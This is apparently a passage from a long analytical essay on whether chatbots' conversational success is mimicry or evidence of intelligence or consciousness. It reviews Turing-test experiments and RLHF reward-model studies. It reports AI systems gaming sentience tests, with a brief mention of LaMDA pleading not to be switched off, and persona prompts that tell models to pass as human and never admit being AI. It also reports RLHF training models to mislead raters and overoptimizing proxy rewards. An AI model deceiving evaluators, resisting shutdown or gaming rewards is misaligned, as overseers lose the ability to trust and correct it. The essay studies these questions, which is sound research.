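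Schwitzgebel went further in an earlier version of the argument, a blog post titled *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), where he concluded that people are not justified in attributing consciousness to such a system at all. That conclusion needed another premise, that any other argument for the system's consciousness would be highly contentious for the foreseeable future. This premise is about the state of consciousness science and has little to do with mimicry, so the argument is better without it.

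### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named the gaming problem in an essay about sentience, which is roughly the ability to have feelings. YFile (2023), a news site at York University in Toronto, quoted them as saying that gaming occurs when non-sentient systems use human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade users of their sentience. One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google chatbot whose output included a plea not to be switched off. Such a plea from a human is evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training data already contained discussions of what it would take for an AI to convince people that it was sentient.

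Andrews and Birch wrote that gaming does not require an intention to deceive. Birch described a more deliberate kind in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. He said that someone studying a large language model, unlike someone studying a mouse, has to worry about whether it knows everything humans find persuasive and has decided that persuading them serves its interests. The two kinds of gaming call for different precautions. Ordinary training can make a system's behaviour persuasive even if the system has no aims, which is enough to make the second premise of the numbered argument true. If the system also pursues aims of its own, its behaviour may change to suit whatever test the evaluators choose.

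According to Andrews and Birch, when gaming occurs the behaviour "can no longer be interpreted as evidence of sentience". That would be correct if the behaviour were exactly as likely without sentience as with it, but gaming can greatly weaken the evidence without eliminating it.

Gaming can also push the likelihood ratio below 1, so that a flawless display counts against the claim it is supposed to support. Greenwashing is one example. Suppose 30% of companies with clean factories and 60% of heavy polluters cover their packaging with leaves and promises about the planet. A shopper who sees this packaging should then become more confident that the company is a heavy polluter. A chatbot that showed every familiar human sign of feeling might be suspicious for a similar reason, if a machine that had feelings would be more likely to show a strange and incomplete set of signs. But it is hard to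 see how anyone could find out whether it would.

A perfect test score can be a reason to doubt a system's intelligence. Suppose a published mathematics test has three mistakes in its answer key, and a system scores 100%. If it had solved the problems correctly, it would have lost marks on those three questions, so the perfect score suggests that it had memorised the key.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a blog reply to a later essay by Birch, accepts that gaming is a major threat to behavioural markers but suggests ways to preserve some of their value. Developers could filter discussions of consciousness out of the training data, which would restore a condition that an earlier test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner relied on. Researchers could hold back some material about consciousness for use in tests. They could also question many variants of the same model and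 give more weight to reports that stay the same across them.

Agreement between variants seems the least helpful of these, because variants of one model share most of their training and would tend to give the same report whether or not it was true. Withholding material from training is more promising, though it works better for testing intelligence than consciousness. Anyone with the right expertise can write a new problem and check the machine's solution, but there is no known correct answer to check against when the question is what the machine feels.

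### From consciousness to intelligence

The undercutting argument applies to intelligence as well as consciousness. If the best explanation of a system's fluent talk about chemistry is that it was trained on chemists' talk, its fluency does not show that it can solve new chemistry problems.

The separation between the visible feature and the further one does not carry over so easily. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that mimicry requires a gap between the two. If one person holds up three fingers and another copies him, she really is holding up three fingers, and there is no further feature for her to lack. She becomes a mimic if three fingers are a club's sign and she raises them to get past the doorkeeper.

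A system can't successfully imitate solving a problem without solving it, just as a person can't imitate holding up three fingers without holding them up. Finding the fault in an unfamiliar computer program is part of functional intelligence, whatever inner process the system uses to find it. Philosophers disagree about whether any amount of problem-solving would amount to consciousness, but we can see that the repaired program runs without settling that question.

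Solving one problem still doesn't show that a system can solve others, since it may have met a very similar fault in training and be helpless with the next one. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by setting more problems of different kinds. Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that any argument for consciousness in current or near-future AI would win a consensus, because consciousness science is so uncertain. An evaluator of functional intelligence, however, seldom has to wait for a theory, because a harder or less familiar problem will usually provide more evidence.

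The mimicry argument is therefore strongest against the parts of a conversation that are only signs of intelligence, such as a confident tone, technical vocabulary or a thoughtful "hmm", and much weaker against those that are exercises of intelligence, such as a correct diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault.

### Trying the premises on cases

Schwitzgebel and Pober's simplest case is a toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on. In people, the word normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy has no intentions, and its designer chose the sound because children would hear it as a greeting. The toy would certainly play the sound whether or not it intended anything, so the sound is no evidence of an intention, and the second premise is true here in its most extreme form.

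Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of a child who repeats the word "blicket" after an adult says it in the presence of a blicket. They do not count this as mimicry, because the child's understanding that the word refers to the object explains why she says it. They are probably right about most children, but a single repetition is weak evidence of understanding, since a child echoing a funny noise would do the same. It would be much better evidence if she picked out a different blicket from a box of toys the next day and named it. They make a similar point about Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied. Alex said "four corner paper" in the presence of square pieces of paper, so his words signaled what was in front of him, even though they drew on a parrot's talent for mimicry.

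Schwitzgebel's example of an AI system that is not a mimic is AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. He says that it played against itself billions of times, and that training strengthened the connections that led to wins and weakened those that led to losses. This made it good at Go, whereas a mimic would only need to look like a Go player. Even a program that started by copying human games could not beat experts by copying only the appearance of good play. AlphaGo's victories are therefore excellent evidence of skill at Go, but they are poor evidence of broad intelligence, for the reason Chollet gave about skill gained through unlimited practice at one task.

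Many recent chatbots have been trained on human text and then rewarded for correct answers. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models "diverge from being pure mimics", but maintain that the patterns established in pretraining are still the main reason the models' output resembles human language.

Mimicry plausibly explains why a chatbot writes idiomatic English and sounds friendly, but it is a poor explanation of a correct answer to a problem nobody had solved. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, describes a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues used a system built on Google's Gemini to attempt 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The system produced apparently new solutions to five of them, and mathematicians verified that these were correct. Feng and colleagues also searched the system's reasoning for signs that it had reproduced existing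 work. If no human text contained the solutions, resemblance to human text cannot fully explain why they were correct.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular feature of a reply is mimicry than whether the system is a mimic. The same reply may contain an apology in the style of customer-service emails and a proof nobody had written before.

The viceroy butterfly shows why we shouldn't conclude too much from mimicry. Textbooks long presented it as a harmless species that benefits from looking like the toxic monarch, but in 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that viceroys are also unpalatable to birds. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that the case is probably more complex than the standard story, and their definition allows a mimic to be toxic as long as the resemblance explains its wings better than the toxicity does. So even if the viceroy is a mimic, it would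 be a mistake to infer from this that it is harmless.

In Müllerian mimicry, one toxic species resembles another, which helps predators learn the warning. Schwitzgebel and Pober count this as mimicry. But if every butterfly with a certain pattern is toxic, the pattern is excellent evidence of toxicity, whatever the reason it evolved. This is a problem for anyone who argues that evidence is weak simply because mimicry is present. The strength of the evidence depends on how many butterflies with the pattern are harmless, and the pattern's origin matters only as a clue to that number. The numbered argument avoids this problem because its premises are about how often success occurs without the capacity.

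### Imitating a capacity by acquiring it

Giving a system the relevant capacity may be the most practical way to make it converse exactly as a capable system would. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias raised this possibility in a comment on *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works*. He pointed out that a butterfly that evolved to mimic the monarch's poison, and not just its appearance, would be poisonous.

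Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that this can happen. They write that the obvious way for an organism to act reliably as if it has a long-term memory is to have one. They also describe an arms race in which receivers get better at spotting mimics and mimics get harder to spot. At the extreme, a mimic could fool a "god-like" receiver only by acquiring the feature it was imitating. But a mimic only has to fool the receivers it meets, and most receivers are far from god-like.

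How much a system must learn to satisfy a receiver depends on how closely the receiver checks its answers. Suppose thesystem is asked for the product of 347 and 892, which is 309,524. It could have learned from examples that the product of two such numbers often has six digits, that this one is roughly 350 times 900, and that it must end in 4 because 7 times 2 is 14. It might then answer 312,584. A receiver who does not check will be as satisfied with this as with the right answer, so a system trained on her approval need not learn to multiply. If she checked every digit, with new numbers each time, she would reject nearly all the answers that such shortcuts produce.

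Storage also limits imitation. Gilestro notes that the language model Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while a conservative estimate for its training text is 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is roughly 30 to 100 times smaller than its training data, so it cannot simply be a stored copy of all of it. Gilestro acknowledges that a model can still memorise particular passages and test questions, and that an ordinary file-compression program shrinks text without understanding it. A model could also use methods that fall well between storing every answer and having a general ability, such as the rules of thumb about six digits and a final 4, which take up almost no space.

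The objection succeeds for tasks where acquiring the capacity is the only practical way to succeed. For those tasks the second premise is false, and success is strong evidence of the capacity. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that in other cases a defender of the machine needs either direct evidence of the further feature or an argument that the visible feature requires it, if mimicry can explain the visible feature without the further one. Such an argument is easy to make for long multiplication but hard to make for a letter of condolence.

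### People also learn from people

People learn nearly everything they say from other people. Gilestro complains that critics hold training data against machines, yet regard education as a qualification in people. He points out that nobody asks a mathematician to prove she never met a similar problem at school, since people become good at mathematics by meeting similar problems.

The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks that learning from human text is disqualifying in itself. Schwitzgebel and Pober come close to this when they observe that a pretrained model would have answered differently about Sacramento if the human texts had been different and the world the same. But most people who have never been to California would also say that its capital was Fresno if every book and teacher had told them so. They know the right answer because they learned it from reliable sources, and depending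 on those sources does not make their answer mimicry.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's better reply is that children do more than talk. A child's crying, demands for food and insistent refusals directly signal unhappiness, desire and reluctance. Her words come with a lot of other behaviour that nobody has to explain through other people's texts. Someone talking to a chatbot usually has only its words as evidence.

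The numbered argument does not depend on treating people and machines differently. Its second premise is about how often a method of learning produces success without the capacity, and people already discount each other's performances when the method makes this likely. An actor who has played a surgeon for ten years may be able to talk convincingly about a heart operation, but no hospital would let him perform one. An examiner who discovers that a student saw the exam paper in advance will ignore the mark, without judging whether the student is capable of learning. The objection shows that the same standard should apply to a chatbot, but not that the chatbot meets it.

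### The mimicry trap

Gilestro also argues that some sceptics would discount any performance by a machine, however good. The mimicry trap, as he calls it, has three elements. The sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of entity cannot have a capacity. The entity then behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The sceptic redescribes the behaviour as imitation, contamination or surface pattern-matching, and so keeps the original view. Gilestro accepts that each element can be legitimate on its own, but says the position becomes a trap when no possible evidence could change the verdict.

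Gilestro finds the pattern well before computers. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, published a book of poems in 1773. Gilestro recounts that before it was published, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had written the poems. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro thinks no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because his view of what an African could do determined how he read the poems. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the mistake, and that nothing in the debate about language models is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people. His other examples come from animal research. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and bend wire to reach food, and he says sceptics responded to each discovery by changing the criterion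 for intelligence.

Gilestro proposes a "concession test" to separate reasonable sceptics from those in the trap. A sceptic should imagine that language models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar tasks, and name the point at which she would stop calling the performance mimicry. Her criterion must be testable, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence when a human or an animal meets it. She must set it before the results come in.

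Someone who accepts the numbered argument can pass this test. She might announce that she will credit a system with the ability to program if it repairs at least 80 of 100 faulty programs, with hidden tests to check the repairs. The programs would all be written after the system's training ended, in fields that its developers did not choose. She would draw the same conclusion about a person who managed it. She objects to ordinary conversation as evidence because systems without the ability often succeed at it, but they would be unlikely to repair 80 of these programs.

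Fixing the criterion in advance creates a problem that Gilestro does not discuss. Once a sceptic announces a test, developers can train systems toward it, and by Goodhart's law a pass may be weaker evidence than she expected when she made the promise. If she responds by raising the standard, she will look like someone in the trap. She can avoid this by committing to a procedure instead of a list of questions. She can announce who will write the problems, when they will write them and what score will count, but keep the problems secret.

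Some changes of mind about a test are also justified. Gilestro lists chess, after the victory of IBM's Deep Blue, among the achievements that people dismissed once machines had managed them. But people learned from that victory that a specialised program could play superb chess and do almost nothing else. They had underestimated how likely a machine without broad intelligence was to succeed at chess, and they were right to correct the estimate. Gilestro allows that a single revision of this kind can be reasonable. It would be unreasonable to make the same correction after every success without any evidence that a system lacking the capacity being tested could have produced it.

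Most usefully, he demands that anyone who alleges mimicry say what is missing. Anyone who calls a system a mimic of intelligence is claiming that it lacks some property that real intelligence has. If nobody can say what observable difference the property would make, "mimics intelligence" means no more than "does what an intelligent system does". For functional intelligence, the missing property is the ability to solve other problems, including unfamiliar ones, and a system that lacks it will fail when given such problems.

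Gilestro and Schwitzgebel disagree less than their titles suggest. Gilestro writes about intelligence and makes no claims about consciousness. He also accepts several forms of scepticism, provided that sceptics aim them at particular tests and not at every possible measurement. One is the complaint that standard tests may reward fluency and plausibility instead of the intelligence they are meant to measure. Schwitzgebel and Pober deny only that outward behaviour can settle whether a mimic is conscious. A critic who says that no output could ever be evidence of intelligence, because the system merely predicts the next word, has a much weaker case than they do.

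### A language model on an alien probe

Gilestro asks readers to imagine finding a language model on an extraterrestrial probe. It has the same behaviour and internal representations as one of today's models, but nobody knows how it was made. He expects many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent than today's model, although he has not tested this. If so, their doubts about today's model come from how it was made and not from anything it does.

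Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that an alien and a robot could behave in the same way and deserve different initial verdicts about whether they are conscious. If behaviourally sophisticated aliens exist across the universe and only humans are conscious, they argue, humans would be inexplicably lucky, so the reasonable default is to assume that such aliens are conscious. This default does not apply to known mimics. Since mimicry only arises under unusual conditions, they also think it reasonable to assume that newly discovered aliens are not mimics until there is evidence that they are.

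A system's history can matter without any prejudice against machines, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose capable systems pass a conversational test 90% of the time. Systems without the capacity pass 60% of the time if they were trained on human conversation and 1% of the time otherwise. The people who find the probe put the chance that its system had such training at 10%, whether or not it has the capacity. The probability of a pass without the capacity is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1%, or 6.9%, and the likelihood ratio is about 13. If they later find a record of the training, the ratio falls to 1.5. The system has not changed, but they have learned that it was more likely to pass without the capacity than they had thought.

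Gilestro accepts that construction history is real evidence and says that his example does not prove it irrelevant. He asks how much weight this history can bear as more evidence accumulates about behaviour and internal mechanisms.

The example also has a complication that he does not mention. If the model behaves as it does now, it can write fluent English, name the capital of California and produce a condolence letter in the style of a British solicitor. The finders would conclude almost at once that somebody had trained it on human writing, so they would have the same reason for caution as before. To hide its history fully, the machine would have to converse in an alien language about alien matters, and then human judges could not tell whether it was conversing well.

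The finders could still give the machine problems. If it learned a simple notation from a few examples and used it to prove a theorem no human had proved, they would have good evidence of mathematical ability without knowing who built the machine or why. A model built in California that did the same would deserve the same credit.

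## Turing tests in which a persona prompt changes the result

Persona prompts can help test how much of a chatbot's conversational success comes from its manner, which critics who call chatbots mimics need to know. The prompt leaves the model's training unchanged, so if interrogators take the model for a human much more often with the prompt than without it, the improvement can't come from a newly acquired capacity.

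In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) made this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Their first results circulated in 2025, and the journal version adds a longer test.

### Two witnesses and five minutes

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human and gave a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

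Both models played some games with a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and added: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." The prompt also included the instructions given to human witnesses, recent news and local details such as the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt also told the models to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the prompt therefore gave a model a goal but no instructions for achieving it.

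The experimenters also tested ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had only the basic prompt. The table gives each witness's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
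| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to LLaMa's. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona for its success with judges, after trying five prompts on seven models. The main experiment used new games, so luck in that selection does not inflate the results.

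Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Both models passed with the persona in both groups. Without it, both failed with the undergraduates but passed with the Prolific workers, with win rates of 42% and 47%. A weakness of this criterion is that a small sample makes it easier to meet. GPT-4.5 played only 76 games without the persona against Prolific workers, and the same 42% over four times as many games would clearly have failed. With the persona, its win rate was 73%, which is significantly above 50%, so that pass does not depend on a small sample.

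### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Dennett's quick-probe assumption applies to well-chosen questions, and most of these games contained none that would have been hard for a system without broad ability. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would have answered such questions.

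The reasons interrogators gave were also mostly about manner. They cited linguistic style, such as a typo, in 27% of games and the flow of the conversation in 23%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study by Jones and other colleagues, also found that style and social and emotional factors mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence. In that study, interrogators talked to one witness at a time.

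Interrogators were most often right in games where they wrote something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few tried either. Because interrogators chose their own questions, we can't tell whether these strategies worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers, but were also more accurate with every strategy except one, which suggests that skill or shared background explains part of the pattern.

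Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training data contain a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. For such questions, the second premise of the argument from mimicry looks very plausible.

When interrogators reached correct verdicts, the reasons they gave most often concerned how directly a witness handled questions and gaps in its knowledge. They did well when they picked the witness who did not know something as the human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying their knowledge.

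### What the prompt contributes

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly, in the sense of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human or departs from their idea of a machine. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the humans. A perfect copy of a randomly chosen participant would win about half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it was distinguishable from people, since reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

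Their interpretation also fits the results for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Some interrogators judged it to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, which they expected to behave differently. Win rates can therefore change when people's expectations change, even if the machines stay the same.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the Turing test a test of "human gullibility" and compares GPT-4.5's performance with that of Eugene Goostman, whose replies were largely canned and evasive. He argues that GPT-4.5 had to be coached into its persona and that nobody has shown it could fool a trained judge for hours. He also writes that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without the persona. GPT-4o did, but only by two points, which is well within chance. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both did better than ELIZA overall without the persona, although GPT-4.5's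 lead was not significant in either group.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a successful machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. But if both witnesses can keep up a few minutes of small talk, slang or a typo may be enough to decide between them, so the winning margin need not reflect anything deep. The human witnesses had no coaching in how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

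Another possibility is that the prompt brings out an ability the model already had. Jones and Bergen note that every AI system needs some kind of instruction, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. The results give this reading some support. Without the persona, the two models were almost level, at 36% and 38%, but with it GPT-4.5 led by 17 points, which suggests that it made better use of the same instructions.

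The persona prompt brings out a real ability to play a character in unscripted conversation. ELIZA lacks this ability, but it may have little to do with solving unfamiliar problems. The games without the persona are arguably closer to a test of functional intelligence, because the model had to find its own way to reach its goal. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". In the persona games, the experimenters had already worked that out for them. Failure without the persona is still ambiguous, because a model might fall back into the polite, tidy writing it learned in post-training even if it could describe a more convincing character.

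ELIZA clearly can't solve unfamiliar problems, so comparing other systems with it gives a rough measure of how strongly a "human" verdict indicates that ability. A single verdict of "human" was 3.2 times as likely for GPT-4.5 with the persona as for ELIZA, and 1.6 times as likely for GPT-4.5 without it. The persona doubled this likelihood ratio without changing the model's ability to solve problems. For GPT-4o the ratio was about 0.9, so ELIZA was slightly more likely to be judged human, even though only GPT-4o can write a working computer program.

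A low win rate in this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks the capacity. A high win rate does show that the system is less limited than programs like ELIZA. To learn what more it shows, the experimenters would have needed to test a system that had mastered the persona but could do little else.

### More time

A second experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes, partly answers Marcus's complaint about short tests. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

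LLaMa won 65% of its shorter games against Prolific workers. The nine-point fall in the longer games could be chance, since each sample had only about 150 games, and ELIZA's win rate fell by a similar amount. Tripling the time did not enable interrogators to identify either language model. But no model played the longer games without the persona, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the persona matters less as a conversation goes on.

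In the five-minute games, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa when the game lasted longer. But they could end those games whenever they liked, so careful interrogators may have chosen to play longer. When everyone had to play for fifteen minutes, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

Fifteen minutes is still much shorter than hours with a trained judge. Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck removed the time limit in *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), a three-player test of GPT-4 Turbo, and only one participant misidentified the model. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports the detection rate as 97% and attributes it to the longer conversations. With a single error, that rate implies only about 30 to 40 verdicts.

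The difference in models is at least as likely an explanation as the extra time. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and interrogators can detect models of its generation quickly. Rahimov and colleagues describe another small study, by Restrepo Echavarría, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp conversations of about seven minutes. Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4o 79% of the time within five minutes. Measuring the effect of the extra time would require testing the same model, with the same prompt, with and without a time limit.

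### Stricter rules

The biggest experiment was "Human or Not?", an online game from 2023. According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes at a time with either another person or one of several models given persona prompts. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that the game was too easy for the machines. Players saw only one partner, so they could not compare a machine with a person. Each player sent four or five messages, and some humans pretended to be bots. A sample of this size gives a very precise estimate, but only of how well people identify their partners under those conditions.

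The critics also say that the personas biased the game, because it then tested strategies for deception instead of the models' "raw ability" to converse. But a chatbot's manner without a persona is no more natural, since its developers chose that manner in post-training. It is better to test a model both with and without a persona, as Rahimov and colleagues did in their own experiment.

The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about one four-hundredth as many adjustable numbers as LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the simple version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the strict version, they first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, then chatted with a human and the model side by side for five minutes. The interrogator and the human witness each received 50 cents for taking part and another 50 if the interrogator was right, which gave the witness a financial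 reason to help the interrogator.

Without a persona prompt, the model fooled 13 of 41 people in the simple test and 2 of 29 in the strict one. With a prompt to make occasional typos, hesitate, tell anecdotes and never admit to being an AI, it fooled 23 of 41 and 9 of 31. The persona raised the share of people fooled by 24 percentage points in the simple test and 22 in the strict one. The strict rules lowered that share by 25 points without the persona and 27 with it, so in this experiment how the model talked and how the researchers ran the test mattered about equally.

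Rahimov and colleagues conclude that AI struggles to keep up the illusion of humanlike intelligence over time, but their strict test changed the time, format, instructions and payment all at once, so their results don't show that time made the difference. They acknowledge that their model was far weaker than the ones Jones and Bergen tested.

With a persona, the tiny model won 29% of its 31 games under strict rules, compared with 21% for GPT-4o without one in Jones and Bergen's test. The gap means little because the sample was small and the judges were different. But if a model with so little ability can do about as well as a much stronger one because of its better manner, win rates are a poor way to rank systems by ability.

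Rahimov and colleagues also say that Jones and Bergen's test environment must be faulty if about a quarter of verdicts favoured ELIZA. Some interrogators may well have been careless, but random guessing pulls every win rate toward 50%, so it could not have produced GPT-4.5's 73%, and it would make the effect of the persona look smaller than it is. Their other objection is that a machine should never beat people at seeming human. This is a mistake, because some people are more convincing than others, and a machine can resemble the convincing ones.

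The next table compares the experiments. Its last column gives the share of games against the machine in which the interrogator judged it to be the human.

| Experiment | Format and time | Model | Games | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" | one partner, 2 minutes | several, with personas | over 1.5 million players | 40% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, simple | one partner, 2 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 41 | 56% |
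| Rahimov and colleagues, strict | two witnesses, 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 31 | 29% |
| Jones and Bergen | two witnesses, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | two witnesses, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer test | two witnesses, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 150 | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | two witnesses, no limit | GPT-4 Turbo | about 30 to 40 | 3% |

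The experiments don't contradict each other, because the low rates at the strict end of the table come from weak or older models, while the high rates come from strong models with a persona prompt and judges who got no bonus for being right. Strict rules may well expose a strong model too, but these results aren't enough to tell.

### Different judges and different personas

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) suggests that a persona does not always help a model pass as human. People and several models talked in groups, and each model had a prompt that gave it a personality. People still told humans from machines 72% of the time, and were most accurate against the largest model. On average, the models' messages were more than three times as long as people's. Length was probably not the only clue, because people did about equally well against models whose messages differed greatly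 in length. A personality may be of little use if the model's other habits show that it is a machine.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a different result from a Finnish test. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were correct 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because they expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. They count the result as a pass, but with only 33 definite verdicts, it is also compatible with judges who would be right two times out of three in a larger test.

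Judges seem to be better at spotting a machine when they know the person it imitates. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models imitated a particular individual. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Both groups were very small. The undergraduates in San Diego may have had a similar advantage, since they could ask about campus slang and places to eat, but they still took GPT-4.5, rather than their fellow student, for the human in 69% of games.

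Expertise might help judges more than familiarity does, but there is little evidence yet. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, and they did not recruit specialists. None of these experiments gave trained, well-paid judges hours to question a strong model with a persona, a test Marcus expects such a model to fail.

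## When human approval rises and correctness does not

Unlike a persona prompt, preference tuning changes the model itself, by training it toward replies that people have said they prefer. Whether a tuned chatbot's popularity is evidence of ability depends on whether those people could tell which of two replies was correct. If they could, training toward their choices should make the model more accurate, but otherwise it may only make the model more convincing.

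### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

People are far too slow to judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers use the scores of a reward model fitted to raters' choices between pairs of replies. The standard formula relating scores to choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, a reply that raters prefer with probability p leads the other by this many points:

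lead = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

As in pretraining, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred reply two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Developers adjust the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

They then train the chatbot to increase this quantity:

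average score − λ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. It is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the replies the tuned chatbot writes. The constant λ sets how heavily the formula penalises this movement. In the ideal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(s ÷ λ). Ideal tuning therefore shifts probability toward high-scoring replies the chatbot could already write, and adds no new ones.

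### How manner earns reward

Raters can produce a reward model that mostly rewards confidence even if they never prefer an answer because it is wrong. For example, suppose raters check the facts in 10% of comparisons. When they check, they pick the correct reply, or choose at random if both are wrong. When they don't check, they pick the more confident reply 80% of the time, or choose at random if both sound equally confident.

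If a correct reply and a wrong one sound equally confident, these raters will prefer the correct one 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.2 points. They will prefer a confident wrong reply to a hesitant wrong one 77% of the time, a lead of 1.2 points, so confidence adds about six times as much reward as correctness.

Suppose that before tuning, half the chatbot's replies are correct and half are confident, and that correctness and confidence are unrelated. With λ equal to 1, ideal tuning would make about 77% of its replies confident but only about 55% correct. If the raters checked 90% of comparisons, about 53% of replies would be confident and about 95% correct. The two cases differ only in the raters' ability or willingness to check.

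*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, its approval by people with limited time, and its score from a reward model fitted to that approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) directly increases only the reward model's score. Approval may not rise with the score because the reward model predicts the raters' approval poorly, and correctness may not rise because the raters make mistakes.

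### Optimizing against a reward model for too long

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a reward model can mislead training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It chose between the replies in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

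One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α describes how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. The gold score peaks when d is α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

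Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Penalising divergence from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings. Keeping a chatbot close to its starting point may therefore limit the damage without making the reward more accurate.

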